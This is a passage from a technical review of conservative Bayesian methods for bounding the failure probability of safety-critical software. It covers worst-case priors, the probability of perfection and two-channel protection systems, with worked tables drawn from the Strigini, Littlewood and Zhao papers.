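and z takes whatever value makes this largest. For x = 0.01 and y = 10⁻⁵ the results are:

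| Failure-free demands | Worst-case mean pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |

After 1,000 demands the worst z is about 10⁻³, or one over the number of demands. Bishop and Bloomfield found the same pattern in a model of individual faults in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). A fault that causes failures at a rate λ escapes a test of length T with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is λe^(−λT). This contribution is greatest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). Testing would probably have exposed a fault with a much higher rate, and a fault with a much lower rate would add little to the failure rate. By the same reasoning, the worst mean in the table is close to y + x/(en), at least from the second row on.

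The paper's own tables use a claim of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If an assessor is 99% confident in that claim, the worst mean is 0.0105 before testing and 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ after 50 clean demands. This is a large improvement for so little testing, but most of the final figure still comes from the assessor's belief. In the 10⁻⁵ example, a thousand clean demands make a very high pfd unlikely, but they hardly test the claim of 10⁻⁵, since a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would pass them 90% of the time. An assessor who was only 90% sure of 10⁻⁵ would get a worst mean of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ from the same tests.

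### Adding a chance of perfection

The worst-case mean pfd never falls below y, however long the testing goes on. The worst-case prior puts the assessor's 99% probability exactly at y and none below it, so the evidence cannot shift any probability to a lower value. Bishop and his colleagues thought this too conservative, because most people would eventually take a very long failure-free record as evidence of a much lower pfd.

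The assessor could add a second statement about a smaller pfd, but people are known to be poor at judging the extremes of a distribution. Bishop and his colleagues thought experts would be more comfortable with a probability of perfection, α, because a simple design and formal verification can support it directly.

With 99% confidence in 5 × 10⁻⁴ as before, and α as part of that 99%, the worst mean after 1,000 clean demands depends heavily on α:

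| Prior probability of perfection (α) | Worst-case mean pfd after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

These figures are right, but the formula behind them stops being conservative after a much longer test. It places all the probability between zero and y at y, which is the worst case only while n is below about 1/y, or 2,000 here. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is a pfd near 10⁻⁴, because a program with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would almost certainly have failed by then, while one near 10⁻⁴ could easily have survived. For α = 0.9, the formula gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, while moving that probability to about 10⁻⁴ gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times as much. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution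 that allows for this shift.

### Using the probability of perfection alone

Strigini and Povyakalo removed the claim about y altogether. Their assessor believes that the program is perfect with probability P and says nothing about how an imperfect program would behave. The program passes n tests, and the question is how likely it is to survive m further demands. For any particular prior, the answer is

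R = [P + (1 − P) E[(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ]] ÷ [P + (1 − P) E[(1 − p)ⁿ]],

where E now averages over the possible pfds of an imperfect program. The task is to find the distribution of those pfds that makes R smallest.

Their first step is a lemma showing that a single value is always at least as bad as a spread of values. It uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of powers, which in this case gives

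E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ (E[(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ])^(n/(n+m)).

Take any distribution of p, and choose a single pfd z that gives the same chance of passing the tests, so that (1 − z)ⁿ = E[(1 − p)ⁿ]. Replacing the distribution with z leaves the denominator of R unchanged. Raising both sides of the inequality to the power (n + m)/n then shows that

(1 − z)ⁿ⁺ᵐ ≤ E[(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ],

so the numerator either falls or stays the same, and so does R.

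The lemma makes sense if one imagines a large batch of imperfect programs. If their pfds differ, testing tends to eliminate the worse ones, and the survivors do better in service than the whole batch would have. If they all have the same pfd, those that pass are no better than those that fail. An assessor who wants the worst case should therefore assume that testing does not filter out the worse imperfect programs.

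It remains to find the worst value of z. Let u = (1 − z)ⁿ be the chance that an imperfect program passes the tests. If the future is as long as the past, so that m = n, then

R = [P + (1 − P)u²] ÷ [P + (1 − P)u].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives (1 − P)u² + 2Pu − P = 0. The positive solution is u = √P ÷ (1 + √P), and at that point R equals 2u. The program's chance of surviving as many demands as it has already handled is therefore at least

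2√P ÷ (1 + √P).

Since u can take any value between 0 and 1 whatever the number of tests, the result holds for every n. It gives 0.83 for P = 0.5 and 0.97 for P = 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety-critical system in a fleet of cars that has gone a year without failing. If the assessor originally gave the system a 50% chance of being perfect, the chance of another year without failure, with the same number of cars, is at least 83%.

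In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior gave a program that had completed a failure-free run about an even chance of completing another of the same length. The new formula guarantees at least an even chance if the assessor's prior probability of perfection is only one ninth, without any assumption about imperfect programs.

Bishop and Bloomfield had derived a similar bound in 2002, but for P = 0.5 and equal periods they obtained 0.875 instead of 0.83. Their figure averages over all possible test outcomes, including those in which the fault appears and engineers remove it, leaving the program perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo's figure applies to a program that has passed all its tests unchanged, so any fault it had is still there.

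### Looking further ahead

The bound weakens as the period of future operation grows. For other values of m the equation for u has no equally simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically:

| Future demands ÷ past demands | Lowest survival probability, P = 0.5 | Lowest survival probability, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.927 |
| 100 | 0.516 | 0.905 |
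| 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.901 |

The first row applies to a reactor protection system that has passed 1,000 tests and is expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime. In the last row, the bound has fallen almost to P, the value the assessor assigned before any testing.

This happens because the worst pfd gets smaller as the assessor looks further ahead. With P = 0.5 and 1,000 past demands, the worst pfd for the next 1,000 is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, and a program with that pfd would have had a 41% chance of passing the tests. For the next 100,000 demands, the worst pfd is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. Such a program passes the tests 95% of the time, so the clean record is very weak evidence against it, but the program has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in the longer period.

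Airliners are an extreme case because all the aircraft of one type might make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in their lifetime, while flight tests before certification provide perhaps a thousand (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). The tests therefore add almost nothing to a prediction for the whole lifetime. But *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, the paper that gives these figures, argues that regulators initially need only enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the additional experience supports a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet.

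With P = 0.9, an operator who plans to double the total number of flights has at least a 97% chance of doing so without a failure. Approving the aircraft in stages like this does not raise the probability, as judged at certification, that the type will complete its whole life safely. That probability remains just above 0.9. Staged approval helps because a regulator can stop or change the plan if something goes wrong, although in aviation the first sign of trouble may be a crash.

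All of this treats P as the probability that the pfd is exactly zero. An assessor might estimate P from similar products that have had long, trouble-free lives, but such a record cannot prove that those products were perfect, since they might only have had tiny pfds. Strigini and Povyakalo use their lemma to show that a single very small pfd can stand in for all the perfect and nearly perfect possibilities. A program with such a pfd has *quasi-perfection*, meaning that it may not be perfect but is very unlikely to fail in the period of interest. The substitution often lowers the bound only slightly. If the small pfd is 10⁻⁹ per flight, the chance of a failure in 3.6 million flights is 0.4%, and a lifetime bound of 0.9 drops to 0.897. However, the bound now falls as the period gets longer, because even a tiny pfd will eventually produce a failure.

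### Why a gloomy prior can be optimistic

An assessor who knew nothing about imperfect programs might prefer to treat all their possible pfds as equally likely. That looks cautious, since it means that an imperfect program fails on half of its demands on average. With a uniform distribution of this kind, the chance of surviving m more demands after n clean ones is

[P + (1 − P)/(n + m + 1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)/(n + 1)].

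For P = 0.5 and n = m = 1,000, this is 0.9995, so the chance of a failure is about 0.05%. In the worst case the chance is 17%, more than 300 times higher, although both calculations use the same probability of perfection and the same tests.

The uniform prior is optimistic because it makes imperfect programs so easy to detect. Only one in 1,001 of them would pass a thousand tests, so a program that does pass is almost certainly perfect. The next table shows this for the case in which an imperfect program has one known pfd and P is 0.5:

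| pfd if the program is imperfect | Chance of surviving 1,000 demands, judged before testing | Chance of surviving the next 1,000, judged after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.500 | 0.99996 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.684 | 0.830 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The first row is the most pessimistic before testing and the most optimistic afterwards, because if an imperfect program failed on every demand, one success would prove perfection. A program with a negligible pfd will pass the tests whether or not it is perfect. The danger comes from programs with pfds between these extremes, which are good enough to pass the tests but bad enough to fail soon after. A uniform distribution gives these intermediate values very little weight.

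Strigini and Povyakalo say that an assessor who has good reasons for a particular distribution should use it. The worst case then shows how much of the predicted reliability comes from that choice. In the example above, nearly all of the confidence beyond 83% comes from assuming that imperfect programs are usually very unreliable.

Strigini and Wright describe a related problem in negotiations between a developer and a regulator. If the two have agreed on a mean pfd and the regulator asks for a wider range of uncertainty around it as a precaution, the predicted chance of a failure-free life can rise. A system whose pfd is known to be almost exactly 10⁻⁴ has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A system that is perfect with 99% probability and otherwise fails every time has a mean pfd of 10⁻², a hundred times worse, but a 99% chance of surviving the same 1,000 demands. For a system that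 must never fail, it may therefore be more cautious to accept an expert's overconfidence in the mean than to widen the range.

### A different worst case for each question

No single prior is the worst for every purpose. The worst-case value of z depends on the number of tests, how far ahead the assessor is looking and the quantity the assessor wants to know. Salako and Muhammad therefore call the conservatism of CBI relative rather than absolute. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the worst prior for a survival probability to calculate something else, such as an upper limit on the pfd.

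Bishop and his colleagues gave a similar warning in 2011 but did not fully follow it. Their tables also list a probability of perfection after testing, which they calculated from the prior that gives the worst mean pfd and described as conservative. For 99% confidence in 5 × 10⁻⁴ and an initial α of 0.5, the table gives 62% after 1,000 clean demands. But if most of the assessor's remaining belief lies just above zero instead of at y, the probability of perfection rises only from 50% to 50.2%, because an almost perfect program is about as likely to pass the tests as a perfect one. Later work addressed the separate question of how much an assessor can learn about perfection from clean operation.

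In another respect, their warning was too strict. They wrote that it would be incorrect to predict survival over m demands by raising the complement of the worst mean pfd to the power m. Strigini and Wright's theorem shows that this is safe, because treating a mean as the true value always underestimates survival, but it gives a weaker bound than finding the worst case for survival directly. For P = 0.5 and 1,000 clean demands, the worst mean pfd is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which guarantees a 76% chance of surviving the next 1,000, whereas the direct calculation guarantees 83%.

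The same goes for multiplying bounds. A type of aircraft that has made 1,000 flights must double its total 17 times to pass 131 million flights. Multiplying the guaranteed 97.4% for each doubling gives 64%, although the bound for the whole period is just over 90%. The product is too low because it uses a different worst-case pfd for each doubling, while a real program has one pfd throughout.

### What one failure does to the claim

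One objection to basing a safety claim on perfection is that a single failure invalidates the claim. Suppose a program handles 999,999 demands correctly and fails on one. It is not perfect, so P drops to zero. Because the assessor has said nothing else about the pfd, the lowest possible probability that the program will handle the next demand correctly is also zero.

This happens because Bayes' rule can only compare the possibilities that a prior contains. One prior that fits the assessor's statement puts all the probability of imperfection at a pfd very close to 1. Once the failure has ruled out perfection, that value is the only one left, even though so many of the million results could hardly have been successes if the pfd were near 1.

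Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage because it matches how people treat critical products. If a system thought to be free of design faults fails, its owners normally withdraw it and repair the fault, which creates a new product that needs a new prior. Otherwise, they have to show that the cause was not a design fault, or that the fault has an acceptably low pfd. Any of these responses ends the original argument. Littlewood and Rushby had imposed much the same condition on their possibly perfect channel.

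That answer suits a reactor's protection system, because the owners can shut down the plant while they investigate. It is less helpful for products that stay in use after an occasional failure, because the assessor still needs a number. Salako and Muhammad defend the zero as an accurate report of how little the assessor has claimed. To avoid the zero, the assessor must make at least two more statements about the pfd of an imperfect program, dividing its possible values into three ranges. One statement, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below some limit, is not enough, because the worst prior can put all the probability below the limit so close to zero that the failure practically rules out those values as well as perfection. A later general theorem covers records that include failures.

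### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Statisticians had studied more general versions of this problem by the early 1990s as *robust Bayesian analysis*. Like users of CBI, robust analysts consider a collection of priors, but they calculate both the lowest and the highest answers and use the distance between them to judge how much the choice of prior matters. In Strigini and Povyakalo's example, with P = 0.5 and equal past and future periods, the answers range from 0.83 up to 1. A robust analyst would conclude that the result is sensitive to the prior, whereas someone using CBI would ask only whether 0.83 is good enough.

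Salako and Muhammad describe CBI as a special case of a decision rule called conditional Γ-maximin, where Γ is the collection of priors. Under this rule, the assessor finds the worst expected result of each action across these priors, given the evidence, and chooses the action whose worst result is best. The two actions here are rejecting the system, whose value is fixed at the lowest survival probability the assessor would accept, and accepting it, whose value is its actual survival probability. The assessor therefore accepts the system only if the CBI bound reaches the required level.

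The researchers at City contributed exact solutions for the few statements that software assessors can plausibly make. Salako and Muhammad show that the bound approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor adds more detailed statements, up to a complete prior. CBI therefore lets an assessor see what each extra belief adds to the result and decide whether that belief is worth defending.

CBI still requires exact numbers for the beliefs the assessor states. The theory of *imprecise probability* allows a range for each probability instead, and Salako and Muhammad suggest combining it with CBI. This is simple for the probability of perfection, P, because the bound rises with P, so the worst case is always the bottom of the range. An assessor who says only that P is between 0.8 and 0.95 should use 0.8, which guarantees at least a 94% chance that the program will survive as many further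 demands as it has already handled.

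## Two channels when beliefs about them are linked, 2013–2021

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a two-channel system, C + PA × PB, deals crudely with doubts that should lower confidence in both channels, putting them all into the single number C. One such doubt is a suspicion that the developers misread a requirement. Researchers at City then looked for bounds that hold however strongly an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are linked.

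### Multiply the claims, add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, ask for one statement about each channel. Let pA again be channel A's pfd and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect. The assessor has a doubt dA about the claim that pA is below a, and a doubt dB about the claim that pB is below b. If both claims are true, pA × pB is below a × b, and so is the system's pfd. The conclusion can be wrong only if at least one claim is wrong. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Hence

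P(system pfd < a × b) ≥ 1 − (dA + dB).

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

Ignoring the link between the beliefs makes little difference here. If the beliefs were independent, both claims would be true with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If A's claim could be wrong only when B's was too, the probability would be 90%. For the same doubts about each channel, a shared cause of doubt therefore makes it more likely that both claims are true. Adding the doubts is cautious because it counts the shared cause twice.

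An assessor who can describe a whole distribution for each channel can choose how to divide the total doubt. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor has 10% doubt about a claim of 10⁻³ for A and 10% doubt about a claim of 10⁻² for B. Keeping the total doubt at 10% leaves about 5% for each channel, so both claims have to be slightly weaker. The assessor can then claim, with 10% doubt, a system pfd below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 10⁻⁵ given by multiplying the two original claims.

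The rule applies only if one channel might be perfect. For pairs with no such channel, Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* starts from the assessor's probability that the channels' failures are "not worse than independence".

### From a confidence level to a mean

Having 85% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁸ does not determine the mean pfd. There is still a 15% chance that the pfd is worse, and in that case the system might fail every time, so the mean could be 0.15.

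The separate statements about the channels give a somewhat better limit. The mean of pA × pB is highest when the doubts overlap as much as possible, whereas the confidence was lowest when they did not overlap at all. In the example, the worst arrangement is:

| Case | Probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims wrong | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the claim about B wrong | 0.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
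| Both claims right | 0.90 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

The average is 0.050005. In general, if dA is the smaller doubt, the mean is at most

dA + a(dB − dA) + ab(1 − dB),

which is usually close to dA. Littlewood and Povyakalo's own example has 95% confidence in 10⁻⁵ for A and in 10⁻² for B. The assessor can then be 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷, but the bound on the mean is 0.05. In effect the smaller doubt has taken the place of C, and few assessors could reduce it to the 10⁻⁵ that Littlewood and Rushby used.

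Some safety assessors told the two researchers that they were also certain of a weaker limit for each channel. If pA is certainly below 10⁻³ and pB certainly below 10⁻¹, the worst case when both claims are wrong is a product of 10⁻⁴ instead of 1. The bound on the mean then falls to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ (the paper prints 10⁻⁵ because of an arithmetic error), about 20 times lower than the product of the two limits. This result depends entirely on the assessors being certain of those limits. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a misread requirement defeats both channels would add 10⁻³ to the mean, far more than everything else combined.

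The third option is to state a mean and a standard deviation for each channel. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then gives

mean of pA × pB ≤ √(mean of pA²) × √(mean of pB²),

where the mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance. A slightly looser version adds one standard deviation to each mean before multiplying. Littlewood and Povyakalo had heard assessors argue that pessimistic figures for the channels would make up for any dependence between their beliefs, and this result shows how much pessimism is enough.

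For the assessor who was 99% sure that both teams had the right requirements, the correct mean was 1.0 × 10⁻³, and the formula with C gave 0.01. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound equals the correct mean exactly, because pA is always a tenth of pB. But nearly all of each standard deviation comes from the 1% case in which the requirements are wrong, so the assessor must have considered that case and put numbers on it. The means alone would not be enough, because a mean of 10⁻⁵ for channel A might represent a 10⁻⁵ chance that A always fails, and B might be imperfect in just that case.

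### Replacing perfection with quasi-perfection

These bounds take the claim about B as given. It is hard to strengthen that claim by testing B, because a program with a tiny pfd passes tests almost as reliably as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore use quasi-perfection, which Strigini and Povyakalo had applied to single programs. B is quasi-perfect if its pfd is no more than a small number ε. For a reactor with 100 expected demands in 50 years, a quasi-perfect channel with ε = 10⁻⁴ has at least a 99% chance of never failing in that time.

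Let pB now be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. In that case Zhao and colleagues assume, as before, that B fails whenever A does, which contributes pA × pB. If B is quasi-perfect, the system can fail only when B fails, and the probability of that is at most ε. Hence

system pfd ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Setting ε to zero gives the original bound. The first term does not shrink as A improves, because A may also fail on the few demands where a quasi-perfect B fails. So the bound cannot fall below ε unless A's own probability of failure on demand is below ε. An ε of 10⁻⁴ may be small enough for one reactor's lifetime, but it would be too large to meet Sizewell B's target of 10⁻⁷.

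If an assessor is 95% confident in a bound of 10⁻⁵ for A and 95% confident in a bound of 10⁻² for B, the two 5% doubts still add to 10%. With an ε of 10⁻⁷, the assessor can then be 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. With a claim of true perfection, the bound was 10⁻⁷.

To work out what testing adds, Zhao and colleagues consider all the programs that B's developers might have written. A fraction θ of them are perfect, and a fraction s have a pfd above some value y. The least favourable possibility is that all the imperfect programs have pfds at ε, just above it, or just above y. After n clean demands, the probability that B is quasi-perfect is then at least

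θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ − s)(1 − ε)ⁿ + s(1 − y)ⁿ].

When n is much larger than 1/ε, the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to zero and the result is close to 1. For true perfection, ε is zero and the factor stays at 1, so no amount of testing can rule out the nearly perfect programs.

In the worked cases, ε is 10⁻⁶, y is about 0.0014, and the assessor is 95% confident in each of three statements: pA is below 10⁻⁴, s is at least 0.074, and θ is at least the value in the table. The three 5% doubts add up to 15%, so each entry is a limit on the system's pfd with at least 85% confidence.

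| Clean demands on B | θ ≥ 0.22, quasi-perfection | θ ≥ 0.22, perfection | θ ≥ 0.9, quasi-perfection | θ ≥ 0.9, perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The numbers are only illustrative, loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, six of which never failed. Quasi-perfection makes a large difference only in the last row, where the number of tests exceeds 1/ε. Since both methods are conservative, Zhao and colleagues advise applying both and using the better result.

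Simpler arguments do nearly as well in much of the table. The assessor already had 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ for channel A alone, so the shorter tests of B add almost nothing when θ is 0.22. After 10 million clean demands, the ordinary analysis supports a pfd below 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ for B alone with 99% confidence, and the pair cannot fail more often than B does. The elaborate method is worthwhile when θ is 0.9 and the test is shorter. After 100,000 clean demands, the ordinary analysis supports only 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for B. But the elaborate method's advantage comes mostly from the assessor's strong prior belief that B's developers usually write perfect programs.

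A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who were unwilling to describe a whole distribution would be more willing to state a few points on it, since a mistake would have the same legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues replied that stating a few points is still difficult but considerably simpler. They argued that an assessor who cannot do even that cannot make a trustworthy claim by this method and should decline to make one.

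### Recording what each channel did

In tests of a two-channel system, a *black-box* assessment records only whether the whole system failed, while a *white-box* assessment records the result for each channel. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, compared the two for channels A and B with known pfds of 0.001 and 0.0005. In 10,000 demands, A fails ten times and B five times. If no failures coincide, the black-box median estimate of the system's pfd is 7 × 10⁻⁵ and the white-box median is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If all five of B's failures coincide with failures of A, the medians are 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ respectively. Ignoring the channel results can therefore make a system look either worse or better than it does when they are included. With Dirichlet priors, a standard family, the two methods always give the same estimate for the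 system.

White-box assessment can also mislead. In the same example, if neither channel fails during testing, the median rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. Because the assessor has fixed both channels' pfds in advance, a clean record suggests that their failures fall on the same few demands.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, applied white-box assessment to a two-channel system in which channel B may be perfect. In the prior, Littlewood and Rushby's pessimistic assumption holds exactly, so an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The system is therefore perfect if B is perfect, and otherwise exactly as reliable as A.

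If no failures occur, black-box and white-box assessment both predict a better system than before, and Popov proves that the pessimistic assumption still holds after updating. But they can raise the probability of perfection by different amounts. In Popov's example, B has a 50% chance of being perfect, and A's pfd averages about 10⁻³ and cannot exceed 0.01. After 5,000 demands without a failure, the black-box probability that the system is perfect is about 86%. In the strictest white-box version, an imperfect B fails only on demands where A also fails, and the probability remains 50%. A handled every demand, so none of them could have revealed a fault in B. Popov states that the probability rises even in this version, but a run without failures is equally likely, with probability (1 − pA)ⁿ, whether or not B is perfect.

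Black-box assessment is most misleading when B fails on a demand that A handles. The failure proves that B is imperfect, so white-box assessment rates the system no better than A. But the system as a whole has still succeeded 5,000 times, so the black-box probability of perfection remains 86%. If both channels fail on the same demand, both methods correctly reduce the system's probability of perfection to zero.

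Under the assumption, only a perfect B could succeed where A fails. The white-box result is therefore absurd if A fails even once and B handles the demand, because the assessor becomes certain that B is perfect. Popov concludes that the conservative prior is brittle and may not suit practical assessment. Littlewood and Rushby, however, used the assumption only to put an upper limit on the final answer, after the assessor had taken all the evidence into account. The assumption is safe for that purpose, but Bayes' rule needs a realistic description of how B behaves, and the assumption is not one. An assessor can still record each channel's results, and abandon the claim of perfection if B fails, without adopting Popov's prior.

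### What each method needs

| Method | What the assessor states | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Rushby | The chance of a common fault, C, and a mean for each channel | A bound on the mean pfd, never below C |
| Littlewood and Povyakalo, with claims | One claim and one doubt for each channel | Confidence in the product of the claims, and a bound on the mean close to the smaller doubt |
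| Littlewood and Povyakalo, with means | A mean and a standard deviation for each channel | A bound on the mean pfd |
| Zhao and colleagues | A threshold ε, a claim about A, and lower limits on θ and s, each with a doubt | A confidence bound on the pfd that improves with clean tests of B |
| Popov | A full distribution for A's pfd, the probability that B is perfect, and each channel's test results | A full distribution for the system's pfd, unusable if A fails alone |

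The choice between a mean and a confidence statement depends partly on how the rest of the safety case will use the result. A mean is a single number that fits easily into a larger calculation. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that carrying a confidence statement through the case for a whole plant could be very difficult. But a confidence statement can be much more useful for assessing survival over a lifetime of demands. In the first example, 85% confidence in 10⁻⁸ guarantees about an 85% chance of surviving 100 demands, while treating the bound of 0.05 on the mean as the true pfd guarantees only 0.6%.

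## Learning about perfection from operating experience, 2013–2022

The methods for two-channel systems all require the assessor to judge the probability that the simple channel is perfect. A long record without failures should raise that probability. Researchers at City worked out by how much, first using the program's own record and then using the records of earlier products and older versions.

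### Why a clean record may add nothing

Let P be the assessor's prior probability of perfection. After n clean demands, Bayes' rule gives a probability of perfection of

P ÷ [P + (1 − P) × E[(1 − p)ⁿ]],

where E averages over the possible pfds of an imperfect program. If the assessor has said nothing about those pfds, the worst case puts them all arbitrarily close to zero. The average is then practically 1, and the result is P again however long the testing lasts.

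Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, therefore ask for one more belief. The assessor chooses a pfd y and states the probability x that the program is worse than that. This leaves a probability of 1 − P − x that the program is imperfect but better than y. The worst case is the same as for quasi-perfection with ε set to zero: this middle portion lies just above zero, and the portion x lies at y. The probability of perfection after n clean demands is then at least

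P ÷ [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

With P = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 10⁻³, the bound rises to 0.929 after 1,000 clean demands and 0.947 after 10,000. It never exceeds P ÷ (1 − x), which is about 0.947 here, because testing can eliminate only the portion x.

The bound rises with x, so an assessor who had more doubts beforehand learns more from failure-free tests. An assessor who claims only to be *at least* 95% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³ has not ruled out an x of zero, in which case the tests add nothing. To gain anything from the tests, the assessor has to argue that the program had a definite minimum chance of being bad, which is an odd argument to make in a safety case.

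Removing the middle portion altogether would make failure-free testing very strong evidence of perfection. With P still at 0.9, an assessor who is certain that the pfd is either zero or at least 10⁻³ would reach a 0.999995 probability of perfection after 10,000 failure-free demands. This is the testability calculation of the 1990s with y in place of δ. Zhao and colleagues consider such certainty about the pfd unreasonable.

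### Which priors to rule out

Zhao and colleagues propose the milder restriction of keeping only priors that have a lump of probability at zero and a smooth curve, without gaps, over all the other values. This excludes the worst-case prior, which concentrates probability on single values above zero. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that a program has a 20% chance of a pfd of exactly 0.1234.

Smoothness alone is not enough, because a smooth curve can rise so steeply towards zero that it behaves almost like a second lump. To illustrate, they use the beta family, a standard set of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The worst of these is U-shaped and infinitely high at both ends, and with it 100,000 clean demands raise the probability of perfection only from 0.9 to 0.948. They then rule out U shapes as well, on the grounds that no reasonable assessor would hold such beliefs. Among the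 curves that remain, the worst appears to be

b(1 − p)^(b−1),

although they had not proved this. The beliefs about x and y fix b, which is 693 here. Under this curve, n clean demands multiply the odds of perfection by 1 + n/b.

| Clean demands | Any prior that fits the beliefs | Beta curves, U shapes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| 100,000 | 0.947 | 0.9992 |

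The useful-looking results in the last column depend on a belief the assessor never stated. With b at 693, an imperfect program has only a 0.7% chance of a pfd below 10⁻⁵, but Adams's data on IBM systems suggest that very small failure probabilities are common. An assessor who thought each power of ten equally likely would need a curve that climbs steeply as the pfd approaches zero, and the exclusion rules out curves of that kind. Zhao and colleagues concede that a regulator might reasonably reject the beta family. They leave open how much an assessor could learn under a weaker restriction, such as requiring only that the curve have a single peak.

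### Evidence from earlier products

Developers of critical systems often argue that they have built similar systems before and that none has failed. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turn this argument into a two-level calculation. At the lower level, each product has its own pfd, and its demands are independent trials. At the upper level, the development process creates products whose pfds vary, and a fraction θ of them are perfect. Before anyone tests the next product, θ is its probability of perfection. The assessor does not know θ but can learn about it from the earlier products.

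Suppose that k earlier products have each handled n demands without failure. A product with such a record is either perfect, which has probability θ, or imperfect and lucky. Call the second probability R. The chance that all k records are clean is then

(θ + R)ᵏ.

An assessor therefore needs beliefs about only two quantities, θ and R, and can leave the distribution of pfds among imperfect products unspecified.

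Conservative inference can give strange results when the assessor states too few beliefs. An assessor who says only that they are 95% sure that θ is at least 0.9 learns nothing from any number of clean products. If they add a single belief about R, clean products can even increase their doubt. In one example, the assessor is also 95% sure that R is at least 0.09, and after ten clean products their doubt that θ is at least 0.9 has risen from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the worst-case prior includes a process that makes slightly less than 90% of its products perfect and the rest so nearly perfect that they always pass. Such a process never produces a failure, so every clean record makes it more probable.

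To get useful results, the assessor must state two points on the distribution of θ, one on the distribution of R, and an upper bound that R is certain not to exceed. In the main example, the assessor assigns a probability of 5% each to θ being below 0.9, θ being between 0.9 and 0.99, and R being below 0.009. The table shows the remaining doubt that θ is at least 0.9. The last entry applies the paper's formula to a case that the paper does not tabulate.

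| Ceiling on R | After 10 clean products | After 50 clean products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0095 | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.06 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.0999 | 5.2% | 5.6% |

The ceiling matters so much because it limits the proportion of faulty products that could survive n demands without failing. If 10% of products are imperfect, a ceiling of 0.0095 means that fewer than one in ten of those would survive. The assessor must already believe that operation exposes nearly all faulty products, which is a weaker form of the testability assumption.

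Zhao and colleagues suggest that a regulator and a plant operator could negotiate over these numbers instead of the final claim. In their example with 50 clean products, the operator's doubt falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the regulator's falls from 10% to 0.12%. But if the regulator will accept no ceiling lower than 0.098, its doubt rises from 10% to 11%. The negotiation would therefore be largely about how often a faulty product can appear to be good.

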